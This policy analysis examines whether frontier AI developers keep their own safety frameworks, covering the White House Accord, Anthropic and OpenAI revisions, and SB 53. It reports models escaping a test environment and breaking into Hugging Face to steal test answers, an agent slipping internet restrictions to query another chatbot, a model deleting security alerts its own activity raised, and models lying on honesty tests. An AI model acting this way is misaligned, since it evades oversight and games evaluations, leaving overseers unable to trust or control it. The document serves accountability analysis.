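A company can meet the first auditing deadline by signing a contract. Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The wording on the board meeting is even weaker, since companies "will aim to" hold one, according to CNA (2026).

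Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology, as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports. The best argument for the Accord is that developers do much of their own safety testing, and it would add an outside party. It could also lead to a law, since the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

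The main objection to the Accord is that the companies will largely judge themselves. Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, and Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. A different auditor could therefore approve each of the six companies by a different standard. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which might eventually solve this problem.

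### What a useful score of the Accord would measure

In February 2027 somebody will probably publish a table showing which companies met the Accord's targets. Most of the targets would be easy to meet, and companies would get credit for some things they already had. When Stelling and colleagues rated the frameworks in 2025, OpenAI already had a board committee that could reverse decisions on safety, and Anthropic had already promised an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had almost nothing on either subject. A new auditor at one of these three would be better evidence of change, although the company may already have had arrangements that it never published.

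| Part of the Accord | Easy to count | Better evidence of a change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of models | The company announced a plan | Share of staged break-ins that the monitoring caught, before and after |
| Internal team | The team exists | Problems the team found, and how quickly the company fixed them |
| Outside auditor | The company hired one | Which models the auditor tested before release, and with what access |
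| Board committee | The committee met | Launches it delayed or decisions it reversed |

Staged break-ins are a better measure of a company's monitoring than recorded incidents, which can rise when monitoring improves. If an auditor secretly stages 20 break-ins in January and 20 in June, and the company catches eight the first time and 16 the second, its monitoring has almost certainly improved, however many real incidents it reports.

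A score should also distinguish between a company that did not keep a commitment and one that did not disclose whether it had, which Wang and colleagues could not do with public documents alone. An auditor with access to a company's records could usually tell the difference and publish a yes or no without revealing security details. To avoid New York's problem, each company would have to list every model it trained and say which ones the audit covered. Otherwise a company could submit its safest model and leave out the one its own staff use for research. It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor, since auditors in Gujarat became far more honest when the plants no longer did so.

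Even a good score would not show that the Accord caused an improvement, because new laws and the recent incidents also push companies to improve. Amazon and Microsoft offer a rough comparison because they face many of the same laws but have not signed. If they hire outside auditors as quickly as the signatories do, the Accord probably had little effect on the signatories' hiring of auditors.

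## Decisions in which a developer's safety policy was costly to follow

The first targets in the White House Accord are easy to meet, so a company's meeting them is weak evidence that they changed its behavior. A developer's own policy is a better test when it would delay or weaken a product the developer wants to release, because the developer must then accept that setback or find a way around the rule. Several conflicts of this kind became public in 2025 and 2026. For each, it helps to know what the policy required beforehand, whether the company changed the rule or its meaning before acting, what the company stood to lose by complying, and who could check.

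### Claude Opus 4 and the next safety level

Anthropic's 2023 policy set stricter protections for more dangerous models, in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic designed the third level, ASL-3, partly for models that could substantially help someone make or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to get ASL-3 protections. In internal tests, it had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on making biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic had not shown that the model crossed the ASL-3 threshold but could not clearly rule it out, and described the protections as "precautionary and provisional".

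The protections included tighter security against theft of the model's weights, classifiers that screened for weapons-related content, and rewards for people who found ways around them. These measures take staff and computing power, and a classifier may block a biologist's legitimate question. Anthropic judged its own compliance, so it could have resolved the doubt in its own favour. The launch is therefore fairly good evidence that the policy affected a decision. But Anthropic did not have to give up the launch, and a company worried about biological weapons might have added the same classifiers without a policy.

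The launch of Opus 4 would also have broken one of the policy's original promises if Anthropic had not already dropped it. In 2023 the company had committed to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3", including tests that would warn when a model was getting close. When Opus 4 came out, the policy had thresholds for the next level but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The company did not mention the dropped promise in its main list of revisions, but discussed it in a marked-up document linked from the same page.

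Anthropic made that revision about seven months before the launch, so it was not a last-minute change to get a finished model out. Not every revision loosened the policy. In March 2025, Anthropic said it would add security protections for any model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons, as NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported. But the dropped promise was important because it would have made Anthropic set limits for its next models before it had built them and knew how burdensome the limits would be.

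Anthropic disputed that it could change the policy whenever it liked. Its board has to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. The Trust was supposed to appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024. Obsolete noted that Anthropic's website listed only four directors in May 2025, so this check may not have been fully in place.

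### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic gave up much more in its February 2026 revision, which dropped a promise to pause development if a model crossed a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained the change by saying that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky's explanation in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused several developers of breaking their own rules.

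A serious argument against strict promises is that if a test result would stop a company's main project for months, the people who design and interpret the test have a strong reason to find nothing. A milder rule may lead to more honest testing, but it also requires less of the company when a test does find something.

Karnofsky (2024) defended frequent revision in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, before Anthropic gave up the promise. He compared early safety commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases to find its faults. On this view, critics should worry less about a lack of rigour at the start and ask how often a company revises its policy and whether it eventually settles the open questions. Anthropic's nine versions in under three years would then be a good sign.

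But this argument covers revisions that reflect new knowledge, and Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave a different reason for the 2026 change. He told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate the lost profit. The revision shows that Anthropic was no longer willing to risk having to pause alone, but it does not show that the company avoided a particular pause, because Gallagher does not identify a model that the old rule was about to stop.

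A developer can keep a safety commitment but allow an exception for competition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI makes these judgements itself, but outsiders would learn from the announcement that it had used the exception.

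### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Its requirements for a model rated High in cybersecurity include safeguards against misuse by customers. Before using such a model at large scale internally, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or works against them.

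GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report published with the model, says the company was "activating the associated safeguards" although it had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level. This was a cautious choice, like Anthropic's with Opus 4. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored customers' conversations and required heavy users of its riskier abilities to prove their identity.

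The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken both its framework and California law by leaving out the safeguards against misalignment. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

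The phrase appears in the framework's column explaining why cyber skills are dangerous. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, has no such condition, so the critics' reading fits the text better. OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the framework describes the danger those safeguards address only for autonomous models. The framework also allows OpenAI to argue that a misaligned model could not do severe harm because it lacks autonomy. OpenAI could have tried to meet the requirement with that argument instead of saying that the requirement did not apply.

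OpenAI would then have needed good evidence that the model lacked autonomy, and the evidence was mixed. It tested the model on 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, 16 times each. The model completed 12 of them at least once, compared with eight for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, the model found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts its own activity had set off. But when the security company Irregular gave the model a separate set of multi-stage attacks, it solved none of them.

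Another outside tester, Apollo Research, found that the model rarely deceived people but was very good at sabotaging other AI systems when told to. Apollo warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model is unable to do. OpenAI's defence was such an argument, and the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

OpenAI explained its narrower reading of the framework in the report released with the model, and did not rewrite the framework before the launch. This could mean that the company reinterpreted a rule that had become inconvenient, or that nobody had noticed the unclear wording until a model first reached the High level. Either way, no independent body could settle the dispute before the launch. The Safety Advisory Group is made up of OpenAI's own leaders, and the company's top executives can reject its advice.

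### Gemini 3 Deep Think and Grok

Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for difficult reasoning. According to Gallagher, the update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said that it had also done further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch.

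Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had separate safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model, which is plausible but unproven. Google may have kept its promise, because the rule Gallagher quotes requires evaluations, and Google said it had done some. But outsiders could not see them, and Google's first answer was incomplete at best. If Gallagher is right about the model, Google could have avoided the dispute by waiting only a week and releasing the update and the model together.

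xAI's August 2025 framework set a more precise rule, barring the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is, if anything, more dangerous in a coding agent, because it acts on its own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit. The threshold may have led xAI to make that model more honest, or xAI may have trained it just enough to pass.

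### Five cases of restraint in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also held back work at considerable cost.

| Developer and period | What it held back | Reason it gave | Written rule involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of training on models meant for release, and its largest planned run for longer | A break-in at another company and a possible Critical rating | Halt development of Critical models |
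| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks of training on unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July | None cited |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet | Internal safety case |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by the model | Internal safety standards |
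| Anthropic, November to January | Training of its next frontier model | A higher standard, with no incident | New standard that Anthropic set for itself |

The first case began in July, when two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped a test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Under OpenAI's framework, a model counts as Critical if, for example, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards such a model needs.

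Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that several safety experts thought the models seemed to qualify as Critical. One was Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, but he pointed out that the framework's other definition, which covers unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", left room for dispute. OpenAI did not respond to specific questions about whether the models were Critical.

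On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model that had not taken part in the break-in, might have Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both Astra and the break-in as reasons for the two-week pause. The company wrote that its new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the Astra delay possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

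This case comes closest to a written threshold stopping a developer's work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, also says the framework committed OpenAI to a pause. But OpenAI continued smaller experiments, as well as some training and testing of Astra under the strictest security. That may still have complied with the framework, because its table requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards. Another passage, though, requires the safeguards to be good enough during development as well. OpenAI had also predicted in the framework that it would update the document before any model became Critical, but it announced a rewrite only after Astra had probably reached that level.

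Anthropic at first pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need a similar pause on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The dates suggest that Anthropic had already paused some training when it made its earlier argument. Both statements could be true, but outsiders could not check either.

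### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access was looking for information about a blogger, and its search tool returned unrelated results. The agent discovered that the system for looking up web addresses could still reach the public internet, and used it to send questions to another company's chatbot. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company permanently stopped the agent's training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models.

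OpenAI explained that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Because this assumption was false, the safety case no longer supported training other models in the same environment either. The safety case therefore seems to have contributed to a costly decision, although it was an internal document. Nine days after the incident, OpenAI still called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify its practices, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

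OpenAI did less well with a more specific rule. In August it announced that staff should pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. In September the run failed to stop automatically, staff were unsure whether it should have stopped, and somebody stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, OpenAI broke it about a month after announcing it. OpenAI then took the much more expensive step of stopping its other frontier training.

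The pause led to changes that, at least by OpenAI's own account, complied in substance with the aim of the safety case. OpenAI set teams of its own models to attack its research systems, and they found previously unknown security flaws and hidden ways for agents to communicate. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company said it had used these findings to strengthen its defences before it resumed training on 1 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that the attacking agents found weaknesses in almost every service that OpenAI had left connected for tasks such as record-keeping. The company has since patched its software and restricted its network further.

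### Anthropic's delay without an incident

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next frontier model in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and to make its models behave more reliably. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to this work. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted its own staff's use of another, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

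Amodei pointed out that only a few months often separate the leading American developers. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the six-week delay would use up about half of its lead. But smaller research projects continued, so the delay did not stop all of Anthropic's work.

Amodei presented the delay as a choice to meet a higher standard, not as a requirement of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic accepted this delay, one of its most expensive, nine months after dropping its promise to pause. That counts against the view that a company that weakens its promises must be planning to behave worse. But because the delay was voluntary, nobody outside Anthropic could have insisted on it, or can insist that the company extend it. Amodei has promised to extend it if safety has not improved enough by January, but Anthropic will decide whether it has.

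Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The gap between 14 and 60 days roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic would accept waiting if its rivals had to wait too.

### Policy, incidents or pressure

Most of the restraint of 2026 came after models had misbehaved. If written policies had caused it, it should have come whenever a model crossed a threshold, whether or not anything had gone wrong. The best comparison is between two decisions OpenAI made under the same framework, whose text did not change between them. In February, before any known break-in, OpenAI read a requirement narrowly and launched GPT-5.3-Codex. In August, a few weeks after the Hugging Face incident, it treated a possible Critical rating as a reason to stop.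 The comparison is imperfect, because Critical is a more serious rating than High and the framework's instruction to halt is hard to misread.

OpenAI told reporters that its August measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This is hard to accept in full because, by its own account, OpenAI stopped some uses of its frontier models immediately after the break-in, before it made any judgement about Astra. The urgency probably came mostly from incidents.

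Staff pressure is also a plausible cause of the summer pauses. More than 1,100 employees of four leading developers signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan notes that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. But the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies quickly endorsed the letter, so some of the pressure came from company leaders. The letter and the pauses may also both have been responses to the same incidents. The evidence for staff influence is better for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI stopped the model's release on 28 September after company researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

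Reputation and expected regulation could explain Anthropic's winter delay. Amodei announced it in an essay that called for compulsory testing and limits on the pace of development, and a company that has slowed down voluntarily is more convincing when it asks for a law that would slow everyone. Anthropic had also raised $81 billion on the stock market 11 days earlier, so it could probably afford the delay more easily than before. The delay could still be sincere, but Anthropic might not make the same choice with less money or less to gain from the debate.

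A safety policy can still matter when something else triggers the decision. OpenAI could determine that Astra might be Critical only because it had defined the term, designed tests for it and assigned a committee to review the results. Without that work, the company might have needed another break-in to learn this. The frameworks therefore seem to have helped companies recognise a danger and decide what to stop, while incidents made them willing to accept what they would lose by stopping.

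Developers have also made costly safety decisions without a framework. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. The company had not yet published its first safety policy.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, called the summer pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A competitor can't rely on a pause that is left to its rival's discretion, so it has less reason to pause too.

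### When the law enforces a company's own policy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a developer's own safety policy legally binding. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophes, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. They may change the framework, but they may not mislead people about whether they are complying with it. New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish and follow frameworks. Because developers write the frameworks, the state does not need the technical knowledge to write the rules itself.

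The weakness of this approach is that the company chooses its own obligations. Gallagher reports that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and then, just before the law took effect, published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* to satisfy it. The framework defines levels of risk but does not commit Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. The more detailed *Responsible Scaling Policy* remained voluntary. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with the framework, because it requires so little.

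OpenAI also wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the California law and the European Union's AI Act. It mainly covers models that the company has released. It covers models used internally only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. This limited coverage matters because the break-in at Hugging Face and the September escape both happened during internal testing or training. If California enforces only this document, OpenAI could break a stricter promise in its *Preparedness Framework* without breaking the law, although a false statement about its compliance might still be illegal.

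As Gallagher acknowledges, the writer Dean Ball has defended SB 53's flexibility, arguing that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Ball has a point about technical details, but a legislature could still require every framework to say which test results would stop a launch, and let engineers choose the tests. Companies could then no longer comply with a document that requires almost nothing of them.

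The penalty is also small. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and Anthropic was reportedly taking in nearly $20 billion a year by early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. A company that expected to lose a week's sales by obeying its framework would save money by paying the fine, even for dozens of violations. An official finding that a developer broke its own safety rules could also hurt it with customers and in private lawsuits. But someone has to discover the violation first, and SB 53 does not provide for independent checks. Facilities that promised to police themselves under US environmental law were more likely to do so when regulators inspected them heavily.

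The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was the first public test of the law. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the state did investigate, it would have to decide whether a company can rely on its own reading of unclear wording that it wrote. In many contract disputes, courts read unclear wording against the party that drafted it. Doing the same here would encourage developers to write their safety policies more clearly, but also to put less in them.

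The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, does not need an AI-specific law to act against a company that misleads the public about safety. On 30 September it disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to AI Central. The inquiry concerns how the companies contained their agents and what they disclosed about the incidents. The FTC planned to demand documents and compel executives to testify. It also wanted evidence from METR, a non-profit that had reviewed several of the incidents.

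With these powers, the FTC could learn things that scores based on public documents cannot show, such as whether a company ran a promised test or ignored a warning. The inquiry had been under way for weeks when the FTC disclosed it, so it may have added to the pressure on OpenAI in September. But the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the leading developers' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors, so the agency may be as suspicious of their calls for stricter rules as of their lapses.

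The EU's AI Act has required frontier developers to have a safety policy since August 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how they can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories take on obligations similar to California's, including a duty to follow their own frameworks. A signatory that reinterprets its framework when it launches a model could therefore face questions from regulators in both the EU and California.

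So far, these laws have led to allegations and inquiries but no publicly known penalty against a frontier developer for breaking its own safety framework. This is not surprising so soon after the laws took effect, and investigations can stay secret for a long time. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing a federal requirement to have a safety framework. If Congress did that, SB 53 could become unenforceable before anyone had used it to penalize a developer for breaking its framework.

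### The decisions nobody hears about

These episodes are a biased sample of developers' decisions, so they don't show what usually happens. The Midas Project looks for broken promises, and its complaints account for most of the disputed launches. The pauses are public mainly because the companies announced them, and companies have good reason to announce restraint that makes them look responsible. Developers release many models a year, and most of those launches may have followed the policy without conflict.

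The most important decisions may be the hardest for outsiders to see. Karnofsky's account suggests that pressure influences companies when they judge that a model has not reached a threshold. If that judgement is wrong, no safeguard takes effect, the company does not publicly reinterpret a rule, and the launch looks routine. Costly compliance can also stay hidden, for example if a safety team persuades its colleagues to abandon a dangerous feature months before anyone outside has heard of it.

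An auditor could get a fairer sample from the companies' own records. In its framework, OpenAI commits to documenting the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decisions and reasons. An auditor with access to these files could pick 30 decisions at random and count how often the group asked for a delay or more safeguards, how often executives overruled it, and how often the company changed a threshold in the months before a model would have crossed it.
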